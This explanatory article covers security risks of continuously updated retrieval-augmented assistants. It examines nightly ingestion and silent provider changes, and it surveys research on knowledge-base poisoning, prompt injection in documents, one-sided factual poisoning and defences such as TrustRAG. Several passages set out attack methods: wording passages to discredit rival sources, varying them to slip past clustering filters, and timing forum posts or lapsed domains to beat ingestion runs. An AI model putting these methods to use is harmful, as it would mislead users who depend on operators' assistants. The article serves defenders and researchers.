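# Security risks of continuously updated AI assistants: poisoned knowledge bases and unannounced model changes

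## What can change in an assistant after it is released

An AI assistant answers questions in ordinary language using a large language model, a neural network trained on a vast amount of text to generate similar text. Companies use these assistants on support pages, in internal help desks and to search their own documents. A model's training text does not include last week's price change or a manual that never left the company. Many assistants therefore use software that first fetches passages from a store of documents, the knowledge base, and passes them to the model with the user's question. Engineers call this method retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

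An assistant usually depends on two organisations. The operator runs the assistant for its users, and the provider hosts the model and can change it. For each question, the operator's software contacts an endpoint, the network address at which the provider serves a particular model, and gets text back.

Both organisations keep making changes after release. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) describe such changes from inside one company in *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn*. Product launches change the knowledge base, writers publish and withdraw articles, and engineers update the search index. The instructions, the model and the connected tools also change. They write that even small changes can lead to invented claims, outdated guidance and broken tools.

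### One question, from the user to the answer

A hypothetical company sells accounting software and runs a support assistant. The figures in this example are also invented. The assistant's knowledge base holds 500,000 chunks, which are passages cut from documents, each stored and retrieved as one unit. They come from the company's manuals, support tickets and a public forum where anyone can post. A scheduled job adds or replaces 4,000 chunks every night. The assistant answers 20,000 questions a day. It calls a hosted model by an alias, which is a model name that the provider can point to a newer version.

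A customer asks how to move her licence to a new laptop. The assistant's software first sends her question to an embedding model, which returns an embedding: a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Google's *Embeddings* gives the default length for its current embedding model as 3,072 numbers. The software then compares the question's embedding with those in the index, the searchable structure that holds the embeddings of all 500,000 chunks. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two embeddings a and b,

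cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the products. This sum is divided by the product of the lists' lengths, so only their directions affect the score, which ranges from −1 to 1. If embeddings had only two numbers, a question at (3, 4) and a chunk at (4, 3) would score 24/25, or 0.96, while the same question and a chunk at (−4, 3) would score 0.

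Embeddings handle paraphrases well but are weak on exact strings such as error codes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends storing a keyword index beside them. LinkedIn uses both kinds of search and then reranks the results. Its assistant also decides when a search is worthwhile, whereas simpler systems search on every question.

The software then combines the closest few chunks with the customer's question and the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions on tone, scope and rules. The model receives all of this as one long input and writes its answer from it. Unless the operator labels the chunks by origin, a forum post and a page of the official manual look much alike in that input. An attacker who gets text into a chunk can therefore steer the answer without changing the model or anything the customer typed.

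### One night's ingestion run

The nightly job, called an ingestion run, fetches new or changed sources and adds them to the knowledge base. *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (2026) describes a daily job at a scientific facility that computes a hash of each record, a short fingerprint that changes when the text does. The job compares each hash with the one saved from the previous run and updates only the records that differ, so the amount of work depends on how much changed that day. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) instead describes a full rebuild, in an assistant for scientists who deposit protein structures. A single changed file triggers a rebuild of the whole store in a second table, which then replaces the first without downtime. A full rebuild removes leftover data, but it also runs every document through that day's software, so a new fault in the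 software can affect all of them at once.

Jobs that update an index by timestamp can leave deleted documents behind. Microsoft's *Change and delete detection using indexers for Azure Storage* explains that its scheduled indexing picks up new and changed files automatically but tracks deletions only if the operator sets that up. A manual that a company withdrew last spring can therefore stay searchable. Switching on deletion tracking later does not remove documents that were deleted earlier, so Microsoft suggests building a new index. The job also skips files in a renamed folder because they keep their old timestamps.

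After the job fetches the source material, a parser turns web pages, PDFs and screenshots into plain text, keeping headings, dates and authors as labels where it can. The job then cuts the text into chunks, with small overlaps so that a sentence near a cut keeps its context, and sends each chunk to the embedding model. Chunks and questions have to go through the same embedding model in matching formats. For question answering, Google recommends putting a fixed label before the question and using a different layout, with title and text, for the document. If an engineer edits one of these templates and forgets the other, search can get worse without producing an error message.

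Last, the job writes the embeddings into the index. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises deleting all of a document's old chunks before inserting the new ones, and storing a version number and timestamp with each chunk. The book also notes that embeddings from an old and a new embedding model are incompatible. If the invented company changes embedding models, it has to embed all 500,000 chunks again. At Google's default embedding length, that is about 1.5 billion numbers. On an ordinary night, the job updates 4,000 chunks, or 0.8 per cent of the store.

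### The parts that can change

The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are only one of several parts of an assistant that can change. Serving software routes requests, screens them for safety and picks each next word. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company keeps the weights fixed for a given model ID but can change the serving software, which occasionally alters behaviour slightly. The table lists the parts that can change, from the assistant's documents to its serving software. Entries without a source describe the usual division of labour, not a measured frequency.

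| Part | Who changes it | How often | Does the operator normally hear of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source documents | Staff, customers, forum users | All the time | Yes for its own manuals; no for single tickets and posts |
| Parser | The operator, or the parser's maker | With software releases | Yes if it installs the release itself; a hosted parser can change unannounced |
| Embedding model | The operator, or a provider that retires the old one | Rarely | Yes, with a deadline |
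| Index | The ingestion run | Nightly in the invented case; up to every fifteen minutes in *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* | Only through the job's logs |
| User memory (notes kept from earlier conversations) | The assistant, from what users write | During any conversation | No |
| System prompt and defaults | The operator writes the prompt; the provider sets many defaults | About weekly for prompts at LinkedIn, as Wang and colleagues report | Yes for its own prompt; through change logs for defaults |
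| Connected tools | Whoever runs each tool | Irregularly | If the tool's owner announces it |
| Model weights | The provider, by moving an alias or retiring a version | Every few months | Usually, by email or on a web page |
| Serving software | The provider | Irregularly | Often not |

Notice periods vary considerably. Google promises two weeks' notice by email before it changes the model behind one of its "latest" aliases. According to its change log, the alias for its fast general-purpose model switched models on 21 January 2026 and again on 19 May. Google also announced in the log on 3 December 2025 that it would shut down an embedding model on 14 January 2026, which gave operators six weeks to choose a replacement and re-embed their entire knowledge base.

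Changes to defaults and tools get less attention than changes to models, but they can break an assistant just as thoroughly. Operators who wanted steady answers used to set a low temperature, a parameter that controls how much the model varies its choice of words. Google deprecated that parameter in July 2026. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists it as removed from the interface version dated 21 October 2026, which returns an error for any request that still contains it. On 17 September Google replaced a hosted agent that reads and edits files. The new version's file tools had different names and took different arguments, so operators who ran those tools on their own machines had to rewrite code before the old version's scheduled shutdown 18 days later.

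User memory is the part an operator can most easily do without. LinkedIn's assistant keeps nothing between sessions except what an unfinished task requires. Anything meant to last must pass an evaluation and be added as a versioned file, which the company can inspect and withdraw. An operator gives up that control if its assistant writes its own notes about each user, and a bad note can affect answers long after the conversation in which it arose.

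### Attack, mistake or intended change

Poisoning means placing content in a system's data so that the system later gives the answers an attacker wants, or refuses to answer. The content may sit in a document, an uploaded file or an assistant's memory. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 135 research works on the security of such systems. Of the 64 mainly about attacks, 42 involve poisoning the data before retrieval. Of the 56 mainly about defences, only 4 deal chiefly with that stage. Because these counts cover only papers selected for the survey, they show where researchers have put their effort but are weak evidence of how often criminals carry out such attacks.

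A regression occurs when an update makes the system worse at a task it previously did properly, and it can occur without an attacker. *AI-Assisted Knowledge Access for Legacy Enterprise Asset Management in Energy Operations* (2026) reports that ordinary document updates introduced regressions in one pilot, and that testing each refresh on a fixed set of prompts before release reduced them.

A silent change is a change to an assistant's data, model or software that those who rely on it are not told about. A change can be known to one party and silent to another. An operator may not know that the provider has altered the safety filter, and the operator's customers almost certainly don't know that the operator has rewritten the system prompt.

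An attack, a mistake and an intended change can all produce exactly the same answer. Suppose the accounting company's manual tells customers to back up their data folder and then remove the program from the old laptop. The assistant starts leaving out the backup step, and customers lose their accounting records. An attacker may have posted a false "quick method" on the forum, worded to match questions about moving a licence. A new release of the parser may have dropped the first item of every numbered list, so that the manual's chunk now begins at step two. Or the provider may have moved the alias to a newer model that writes shorter answers and leaves out the backup step.

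The customer sees the same two missing sentences in each case, but the record of what the assistant retrieved would differ. After the attack, it would show a forum post that nobody at the company wrote. After the parsing fault, it would show a damaged passage from the real manual. After the model change, it would show the right passage intact, followed by a poor answer. This is why *Agentic Large Language Models* advises operators to log every query along with the retrieved documents and their versions. Without that log, the company has to guess the cause and may fix the wrong thing. Deleting the forum post does not repair a faulty parser that has damaged thousands of other chunks, and going back to the old model does not remove an attacker's text. LinkedIn once spent hours rebuilding what Wang and colleagues call a polluted index, a term that could describe the result of either a hostile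 upload or a corrupt file.

The causes also overlap. Adding the forum to the knowledge base was a deliberate improvement, since customers often solve problems there before the manual covers them, but it also let strangers add content to the knowledge base.

### Why operators update at all

An operator that tried to avoid this damage by testing one version thoroughly and then leaving it alone would first have to deal with outdated documents. If the invented company stopped its nightly run for 30 days, it would miss 120,000 new or changed chunks, equal to nearly a quarter of the chunks in its store. The assistant would confidently go on quoting old prices and describing menus that no longer exist, because nothing in its data would contradict them.

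Security is the second reason to update an assistant. The parser, the database and the connectors to other systems are ordinary software, and people keep finding flaws in it. Once a flaw is public, an operator that refuses the fix is running a system that attackers know how to enter. Removing the poisoned post also requires a change to the knowledge base, so an operator that freezes the knowledge base leaves the post in place.

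Even if an operator changes nothing in its assistant, the provider can retire the model it runs on. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Requests to that model then fail, so an assistant still set to use it would stop working. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. Google has handled some retirements differently. On 8 October 2026, it listed Gemini 3.5 Flash as deprecated in its change log and wrote that requests for it now go automatically to Gemini 3.6 Flash. An assistant still set to use the old model would then run on one its operator had not tested.

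OpenAI sets a minimum of six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model and three months for specialised variants, and warns that preview models may get as little as two weeks. It gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o mini, announcing on 14 October 2026 that the model would shut down on 14 January 2027. LinkedIn's assistant was using GPT-4o mini when Wang and colleagues wrote. LinkedIn reaches the model through Microsoft's cloud, where the dates may differ, but a company in that position has to plan for a replacement even if it is happy with the old model.

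Updating can also make an assistant better. In a two-week trial on live support traffic, LinkedIn randomly assigned users either to its original assistant, which had a handwritten prompt and fixed retrieval, or to a continuously revised one. With the revised assistant, the share of questions that users settled without human help rose by 9.0 percentage points, and the accuracy of request routing rose by 30.6 points. LinkedIn was testing its own product, and the new assistant also differed in design, so the trial cannot show how much of the gain came from updating. It still suggests that never updating an assistant would mean missing improvements.

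Freezing is more useful as a temporary measure. While LinkedIn searches for a better prompt, it keeps the model and a saved copy of the content fixed, so that any difference in scores comes from the prompt. A full cycle takes hours to days.

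## How much poisoned text it takes to change an answer

A poisoned chunk changes an answer only if two things happen. The search has to return the chunk for the question the attacker cares about, and the model then has to adopt the chunk's claim over whatever else it reads. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. For a single poisoned chunk, the chance of success is roughly a product:

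P(attacker's answer) ≈ P(chunk retrieved) × P(claim adopted, given that the chunk is retrieved)

The attack fails if either factor is close to zero. The size of the knowledge base is not in the formula, and it affects the first factor much less than one might expect.

### Five chunks among 500,000

If an attacker gets five chunks into the accounting company's store of 500,000, the poison makes up 0.001 per cent of the store. If the assistant picked its five chunks per question at random, each question would have about a 1 in 20,000 chance of drawing a poisoned one. At 20,000 questions a day, that would happen about once a day, usually for an unrelated question.

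The software ranks chunks by similarity instead. Suppose the five best clean chunks for the licence question score 0.84, 0.81, 0.79, 0.76 and 0.74. A poisoned chunk that scores 0.80 takes third place and pushes out the lowest-scoring clean one, so it makes up 20 per cent of what the model reads. If all five poisoned chunks score above 0.84, the model reads only poisoned text.

To get one chunk retrieved, the attacker has to beat the fifth-best clean score, 0.74. That score depends on what the company has written about moving licences. Another million chunks about tax tables would not change it, but three more good pages about licences would probably raise it. The five poisoned chunks don't affect answers on other subjects, so the assistant's average accuracy over a day would hardly change even though one group of customers would get a false answer every time.

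### The first measurements

Zou and colleagues tested this on the knowledge bases of three public question sets: Natural Questions (2.7 million texts), HotpotQA (5.2 million) and MS-MARCO (8.8 million). The first two draw on Wikipedia and the third on web pages. They chose 100 factual questions from each set, picked a wrong answer for each question and added five poisoned texts per question. The simulated attacker could not read the knowledge base or query the model. In the harder version of the test, the attacker also knew nothing about the embedding model.

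In that version, with Google's PaLM 2 generating the answers and five texts retrieved, the attacker's answer appeared for 97 per cent of questions from Natural Questions, 99 per cent from HotpotQA and 91 per cent from MS-MARCO. Across eight models, success ranged from 88 to 99 per cent. A larger store gave little protection, with rates of 94 to 100 per cent when it held 21 million Wikipedia passages. Without poisoned texts, the system answered 70 to 83 per cent of the questions correctly.

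The weaker attacks in the same experiment show that it matters both whether a text is retrieved and whether it supports the false answer. On Natural Questions, texts that matched the question but made no false claim filled every retrieved place and succeeded 3 per cent of the time. Texts tuned only to push the model towards an answer were never retrieved and succeeded 2 per cent of the time. A false passage can be enough if it is simply on topic. Plainly written ones, not tailored to match the question, filled about half the places on Natural Questions and succeeded 69 per cent of the time. On HotpotQA, they filled 99 per cent of the places and succeeded every time.

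The experiment's main weakness is that it used five poisoned texts and retrieved only five texts in total. On the Natural Questions dataset, 96 per cent of the retrieved texts were poisoned, so the model rarely had a correct source to compare them with. When Zou and colleagues retrieved more than five texts, the results included more clean ones and the attack succeeded less often.

### When correct text competes

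Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, reran the attack on a newer model, GPT-4o-mini, because Google had withdrawn PaLM 2. The attack's success rate on Natural Questions was 62 per cent, down from 97 per cent. They think the change of model explains most of the difference. They then added more texts containing the correct answer to the knowledge base. After a medium addition, the attack's success rate fell to 11 per cent and the share of correct answers rose from 27 to 65 per cent. After a large addition, the success rate was 3 per cent and the share of correct answers was 89 per cent.

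In the original collection, most of these questions bring up only one text with the correct answer. This also explains an apparent conflict with the earlier result. Zhang and colleagues found that retrieving up to 30 texts barely weakened most attacks on the original collection, because the additional texts were mostly irrelevant. Retrieving more texts helps if the store contains more correct ones.

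This gives the accounting company a reason to cover an important procedure in several places, such as the manual, the release notes and a help article. The protection isn't complete, as one attack in the benchmark still succeeded on 20 per cent of Natural Questions items and 44 per cent of MS-MARCO items after the large addition. Each copy is also one more page to correct when the procedure changes.

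That attack comes from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), which limits the attacker to one poisoned text per question. The text asserts the false answer and discredits the sources that contradict it. The benchmark's reported retrieval scores imply that it used about five such texts per question. In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) kept the original limit, putting one poisoned passage among 2.68 million. The system retrieved ten passages, and GPT-5-mini wrote the answers. He used 921 questions for which the search already returned a correct source, so the model always had evidence against the false answer.

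Korn compared four designs. The standard design searches once and answers. The agentic design lets the model search again and read further before answering. In the debate design, ten copies of the model each read one passage and then argue. The recursive design gives the model about 2,600 related passages and lets it write code to sort and compare them. The table gives percentages, and its last two columns cover questions that a design answered correctly without poison and for which it received the poisoned passage.

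| Design | Correct without poison | Fooled by a plain false passage | Fooled by a passage that discredits its rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.0 | 49.3 | 81.9 |
| Agentic | 92.4 | 14.9 | 43.8 |
| Debate | 56.6 | 44.7 | 45.5 |
| Recursive | 91.5 | 16.1 | 24.4 |

One passage in ten was thus enough to mislead the standard design on four questions in five. In that design, the search returned the plain false passage for about 61.5 per cent of all 921 questions, and the model adopted its claim in 52.1 per cent of those cases. Multiplying these rates, as in the formula, gives 32 per cent, close to the 32.8 per cent that Korn measured. The search returned the stronger passage almost every time, and the model adopted its claim for 83.0 per cent of the questions. Korn attributes 18.0 points of the 50.2-point gap between the two passages to better retrieval and 32.2 to more persuasive text,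 so controls on retrieval alone would not address the larger part.

The agentic design seems to offer the best balance of accuracy and speed for ordinary mistakes, such as an outdated page that contradicts a newer one. A typical answer took 11.0 seconds, compared with 6.4 for the standard design. But with the stronger passage, it failed on more than two in five questions, and 63 per cent of its wrong answers repeated the attacker's language about outdated or incorrect sources. The recursive design did better but took 79.5 seconds. It also processed far more clean text than the others, so the experiment can't separate the effect of diluting the poison from that of better reasoning. The debate design's low accuracy without poison may be partly due to differences between Korn's reimplementation and the original.

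A later single-document experiment, *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), reports similar rates, but Korn's result is much better evidence that one document can be enough in a large store. The *ToxicRAG* attack presents the false answer as a recent update to accepted knowledge. With five passages retrieved, it succeeded on 61 to 91 per cent of questions across three question sets and four small models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. However, the indexes held only 115 to 127 clean passages for Natural Questions, 200 for HotpotQA and 9,139 for MS-MARCO. The poisoned documents for all 100 questions went into the same index, so almost half of the Natural Questions index was poison. Success was lowest, at 61 to 63 per cent, on MS-MARCO, which had the most clean text. All the figures come from single runs without defences.

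### True statements from one side

In all these experiments, the attacker needs the assistant to say something false. On a contested question, an attacker can get the answer they want using only true statements. Suppose customers ask the accounting company's assistant whether to rent the software or buy a permanent licence. A reseller posts a dozen accurate accounts of customers who saved money by renting, and none of customers who paid more by renting. Together the accounts would be misleading, but checking each one for accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem.

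Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, measured this on 210 contested questions across 42 topics. They added between two and seven documents per topic, all arguing for the proposition in one version of the knowledge base and all against it in the other. Two people checked 252 of the 588 documents and judged every one both one-sided and supported by its sources. A separate model then marked each answer as for (+1), neutral (0) or against (−1), and the team averaged the marks:

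s = (number for − number against) / number of valid answers

Scores run from −1 to 1, and a score of 0.37 means that answers in favour outnumber answers against by 37 percentage points. When the added documents made up 6.4 per cent of a topic's for-and-against material, answers by Claude Opus 4.8 scored +0.115 if those documents argued in favour and −0.129 if they argued against. At 18.9 per cent, the scores were +0.373 and −0.325, a difference of about 0.70 on the same questions. Four other models moved in the same directions, though Gemma 4 moved only slightly when the documents argued against.

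Fact-checking misses this because it compares one claim at a time with evidence, and here the evidence supports every claim. The problem is the missing arguments, and checking any single document won't reveal them. Checking for contradictions between sources doesn't help much either, because two true statements on opposite sides of a policy question need not contradict each other.

Yang and colleagues instead control the mix of documents. A small classifier labels the 20 best search results by stance, and the software gives the model two documents in favour, two against and one neutral, looking further down the ranking if one kind is missing. An instruction also tells the model to weigh both sides. Together, these measures brought all eight averages for Claude Opus 4.8 to within 0.034 of zero. Most of the improvement came from the selection, because the instruction alone could not supply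 the missing arguments. The other four models still tilted slightly, by 0.045 to 0.063, when the added documents argued in favour. Classification took about 1.5 per cent of the time needed to generate an answer on a graphics processor, and about 16 per cent on an ordinary processor.

The method gives both sides equal space. This suits a question like capital punishment better than one like whether to back up a data folder, where half the answer would be bad advice. An operator would have to decide which questions are contested, and an attacker could still influence which arguments represent each side.

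### Hidden instructions

A document can also contain a command to the model, such as an order to give a certain answer or refuse a question. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The hidden command works only if the model treats text from a document as if it came from the operator, whereas false content works because the model is designed to repeat its sources. A filter that looks for commands can catch the injected one, but it will miss an ordinary paragraph that gives the wrong steps for moving a licence.

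Whether instructions or false content works better depends on the model. Zou and colleagues found that instructions succeeded on 62 per cent of Natural Questions items and false content on 97 per cent. Zhang and colleagues found the reverse with GPT-4o-mini, where instructions succeeded 94 per cent of the time and false content 62 per cent. Across ten models, the success rate for false content ranged from 54 per cent (GPT-4o) to 76 per cent (Gemini), while the rate for instructions was between 83 and 94 per cent for nine of them. The tenth, Claude, followed instructions in 65 per cent of cases but was about as easy to mislead with false content as GPT-4o, so training a model to ignore commands in documents evidently doesn't make it more resistant to false claims in them.

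Inserted instructions can also stop an assistant from answering. In the same benchmark, one inserted command made GPT-4o-mini refuse 85 per cent of the targeted questions. Defences work better against this kind of attack than against false content. InstructRAG, which has the model first write out which passages help with the question, cut refusals to 7 per cent, but it lowered the success rate of false-content attacks only from 62 to 57 per cent.

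### Defences after the poison is in the store

Some defences filter the retrieved chunks before they reach the model. Others compare the chunks with one another or with the model's own knowledge. Others have the model answer from separate groups of chunks and then combine the answers. Each depends on an assumption about what the poisoned text looks like or how much of it there is.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Divide and Doubt*, built an attack around one such assumption, that poisoned passages resemble one another. They spread the false claim over five passages that differ in style and argument, one of which casts doubt on the evidence for the correct answer. They tested the attack on the full Natural Questions and HotpotQA collections with three open-weight models, retrieving five passages per question.

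The table shows percentages. The two middle columns, from Zhang and colleagues, cover the original PoisonedRAG attack on Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini. The last column averages results across the three models that Chen and colleagues used on HotpotQA, and compares the original attack with the varied one. In both, the attacker doesn't know the embedding model.

| Defence | What it assumes | Attacker's answer | Correct answer | Attacker's answer: original, then varied attack |
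|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 62 | 27 | 90, then 91 |
| Reword the question before searching | Poison fits only one wording | 62 | 25 | Not tested |
| Drop text that a language model rates as unlikely | Poison reads unnaturally | 60 | 27 | Not tested |
| InstructRAG: explain which passages help, then answer | The model can recognise a misleading passage | 57 | 39 | 79, then 81 |
| AstuteRAG: compare passages with the model's own knowledge | The model knows the subject | 58 | 39 | 48, then 63 |
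| RobustRAG: answer from separate groups, then combine | Most groups are clean | 31 | 43 | 68, then 70 |
| ReliabilityRAG: keep passages that agree, weighted by reliability | Clean passages outweigh poison | Not tested | Not tested | 93, then 92 |
| RAGuard: drop odd wording and suspiciously close matches | Poison stands out from clean text | Not tested | Not tested | 6, then 64 |
| SeCon-RAG: filter by meaning and similarity, then check for conflicts | Poisoned passages resemble one another | Not tested | Not tested | 2, then 26 |
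| TrustRAG: drop clusters of similar passages, then check the rest | Poisoned passages resemble one another | 5 | 68 | 2, then 29 |

The filters for unnatural language fail because a language model wrote the poisoned text, which reads as smoothly as the rest. Zou and colleagues found that rewording the question worked slightly better, reducing the attack's success rate from 97 to 87 per cent on Natural Questions. But a paraphrase stays close in meaning to the original, so it tends to retrieve the same chunks. Removing exact duplicates made no difference because the five poisoned texts differed from one another.

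The mathematical guarantees of RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG hold only while the number of poisoned passages stays below a limit. If there are five poisoned passages and the assistant retrieves only five, there may be no clean passage left to outweigh them. Both comparisons therefore test these methods outside the conditions their guarantees cover, and give little evidence of how they would perform against a single poisoned passage. RobustRAG also calls the model separately for each passage or group of passages, so it gets slower and more expensive as the assistant retrieves more.

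TrustRAG gives the best results against the original attack. Across the benchmark's seven attacks that aimed at a particular false answer, accuracy ranged from 1 to 33 per cent without a defence and from 68 to 72 per cent with TrustRAG. Accuracy with TrustRAG probably varies so little because the filter removes most of the retrieved text and the model answers from what it learned in training. That works for facts on Wikipedia, but GPT-4o-mini never learned how the accounting company's customers move a licence, so the same filter could leave it unable to answer.

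Varying the poisoned passages weakens the clustering defences, raising the attack's success rate against TrustRAG from 2.3 to 29.0 per cent, or to 36.3 per cent if the attacker also knows the embedding model. When Chen and colleagues removed the limits on how much wording the passages could share, the success rate against the two clustering defences fell from 43.6 to 26.5 per cent. The rate without a defence stayed at 93 per cent or above, so the variety helps almost entirely by getting passages past the filter.

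RAGuard did even worse, with attack success rising from 6 to 64 per cent. The varied attack had a smaller advantage on Natural Questions, where average success across all settings rose from 54.1 to 60.6 per cent and the original attack did better in 9 of the 27 comparisons. Still, Chen and colleagues wrote their passages without feedback from the defences. An attacker who could test passages against a copy of the filter might well do better.

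Defences also reduce accuracy when no one is attacking. One attack in the benchmark failed completely on Natural Questions because the search never returned its text, so that test gives a rough measure of the loss. Accuracy was 99 per cent with no defence, 98 with InstructRAG, 95 with AstuteRAG, 84 with RobustRAG and 82 with TrustRAG. These figures are only indicative because the questions differed from those in the main test. If the accounting company lost the same 17 points by adding TrustRAG, it would give 3,400 more wrong answers a day to protect the few questions an attacker might target. An operator might reasonably use such a filter only for questions where a wrong answer does serious damage, or send doubtful cases to a person.

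### How far the results carry over

The experiments assume that the poisoned text has already passed any screening and entered the knowledge base, and that the attacker knows which question to target. The second assumption is more realistic than it sounds, because customers of an accounting company ask about moving licences every week and the public forum shows how they phrase it. Follow-up questions are harder to anticipate, and the attacks worked less well when Zhang and colleagues had the software rewrite each question using the earlier conversation.

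Tests on benchmark collections probably overstate the danger for well-documented subjects and may understate it for obscure ones. A company's six pages on its licence procedure resemble the expanded collections, where the original attack mostly failed. An error code that appears in a single old support ticket is a much easier target. Korn's figures don't cover such cases, because he dropped every question for which the search had found no correct source.

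Most of the questions have short answers, such as a name or a date, and Korn found these easiest to corrupt. Longer answers with several parts were harder to corrupt. A support assistant mostly gives procedures, which have several parts, but an attacker who wants customers to lose their records only has to remove the backup step, and an answer with one step missing looks largely correct. Chen and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the response contains the false answer and leaves out the true one, so their test doesn't fit attacks that only remove a step.

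Many operators also search differently from these experiments, which use embeddings to find passages, without the keyword search that LinkedIn adds. Zhang and colleagues suggest that combining similarity measures could make poisoning harder, but they didn't measure by how much. Their tests did show strong resistance in a design that searches only when the model seems to need it, but an assistant for private manuals can rarely skip the search.

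The tested models are the most dated part of the evidence. PaLM 2 has been retired, and the later tests of false answers used GPT-5-mini, open-weight models or systems from 2025 and earlier. Stronger models may be better at noticing that one source disagrees with nine others. They have less evidence of poisoning if the poisoned chunk is the only one that addresses the question, or if everything they read is true, as with Claude Opus 4.8 on contested topics.

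## How poisoned documents get in, and how to check new material

Outside an experiment, an attacker has to get poisoned text through an ingestion run, which usually copies whatever it finds at an approved address. The attacker must control an approved page or an account that can post to one, sometimes for only a few minutes.

### Pages that change after approval

Suppose the accounting company approves a partner's help site as a source. Two years later the partner closes and its web address lapses. A stranger buys the address and posts a false procedure for moving licences, and the nightly job keeps fetching from it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this split-view poisoning, because the person who approved the page saw different content from what the software later downloads.

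Many large image collections used to train AI models are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images afresh. At 2023 prices, an attacker could spend about $60 a year on lapsed addresses and control at least 0.01 per cent of the images in each collection studied. Even a much smaller share can affect a model. The researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, which lists about 400 million, and trained a model on the result. The model misidentified the targeted image 60 per cent of the time.

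Carlini and colleagues also bought some lapsed web addresses and logged the traffic. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They looked for signs that someone had already tried this, but found none. A knowledge base is more exposed than a training collection in one respect. The nightly job can bring a changed page into the accounting company's answers by the next morning, whereas a training collection affects a model only when someone trains one on it.

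To protect an image collection, its maintainer can publish a hash of each image as it was on the day of collection, and the download software then discards any image that no longer matches. Six of the collections now publish hashes. The check stops the attack completely, but it also discards many harmless images, including any that someone has merely resized. Of 2.9 million images still online from a collection first downloaded in 2018, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes in 2023. Looser hashes that tolerate small changes would keep more images, but an attacker can craft an image to fool them.

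An operator can't discard every changed page, since a nightly run is meant to pick up changes. Many ingestion jobs already compare hashes, but they load the new text when the hashes differ. For outside sources, the job can instead hold the new text until someone has reviewed the difference. Hashing the extracted text rather than the whole page helps, because adverts and visitor counters change daily. The operator can also watch who owns each approved address and how many pages on a site change at once. If four-fifths of a partner's help site changes in one night, the partner has either redesigned it or lost control of it, and in either case someone should review the changes before the job loads anything.

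### Posts timed for the nightly run

An attacker who can't take over a page may still be able to edit it briefly. In front-running, the attacker posts false text just before a scheduled collection, so that the collector copies it before a moderator removes it. Carlini and colleagues estimated how well this could work on Wikipedia, which publishes full copies of itself that many training sets use. English Wikipedia makes a copy on the 1st and 20th of each month, going through its articles in numerical order, which takes nearly a day. The researchers could usually predict to within 30 minutes when the process would reach a given article, using the timing of earlier copies and Wikipedia's progress page.

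Editors undo most vandalism quickly, but about 32 per cent of the edits they reverse stay up for more than an hour. The team estimated that an attacker could have got false text into 6.5 per cent of English articles. In other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent, with a median of 8.2 per cent. Smaller editions take less time to copy and change less between copies, so it is often easier to predict when their articles will be copied.

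These are estimates from edit histories, because the team made no edits of their own. Wikipedia would probably ban an account that defaced thousands of articles, so nobody is likely to reach 6.5 per cent. But an attacker targeting a single article could try again each time Wikipedia is copied.

The accounting company makes this easier than Wikipedia does, because its job runs every night. If the job starts at 2 a.m., an attacker can post on the forum at 1.55 and delete the post at 2.30, while the moderators are asleep. Keeping the schedule secret would help only a little. An attacker could work out roughly when the job runs by posting a harmless made-up word and asking the assistant about it every hour until the assistant recognised it.

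Running the job at a random time each day helps more. If a false post stays up for h hours, the chance that a daily run copies it is h/24. Reversing vandalism on English Wikipedia takes 2.5 hours on average, which would give the attacker about a 10 per cent chance. Carlini and colleagues reach the same figure for copying Wikipedia's articles in random order over a full day. However, an attacker who posts once a day for a month has a much better chance:

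1 − (1 − 2.5/24)³⁰ ≈ 0.96

This assumes that the forum's moderators always take the same time to respond and never block the attacker. A random schedule therefore works best together with a waiting period. The job copies new text into a holding area, fetches the page again a day later, and admits the text only if it is unchanged. On English Wikipedia, lengthening the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits that editors reverse before the job admits them from 50 to 90 per cent.

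The second fetch also needs a random time, or the attacker can take the post down after the first fetch and restore it before the second. If a site publishes its edit history, the job can check that the text stayed up between the two fetches. The 90 per cent figure also counts only edits that editors eventually reversed, so it leaves out false statements that nobody noticed. A small forum with two volunteer moderators may be far worse than Wikipedia at catching bad edits, and a waiting period doesn't help if no one reads the page during it.

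### The audit of Ask Astro

In July 2024, security auditors found both kinds of poisoning in a working assistant. Trail of Bits' *Auditing the Ask Astro LLM Q&A app* covers an open-source support assistant from Astronomer, whose customers use Apache Airflow, a program for scheduling data jobs. Ask Astro takes in Astronomer's official documentation and blog, but also user-submitted code, discussions on the code-hosting site GitHub, and questions and answers from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow. Astronomer presents Ask Astro as an example for others to follow, so they may well have copied its faults.

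The auditors rated one of their four findings high severity, and exploiting it needed no technical skill. Ask Astro didn't check whether material had disappeared from its source. An attacker could use several fake accounts to post a complete discussion just before an ingestion run, then delete it. Forum moderators would find nothing to remove, but the assistant would keep using the text. Microsoft's scheduled indexing has a similar gap if the operator doesn't switch on deletion tracking.

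Ask Astro also gave a stranger's comment the same authority as the official manual. Its only filter skipped Stack Overflow answers with a score of zero or lower, and the same fake accounts could probably have upvoted answers to get past it.

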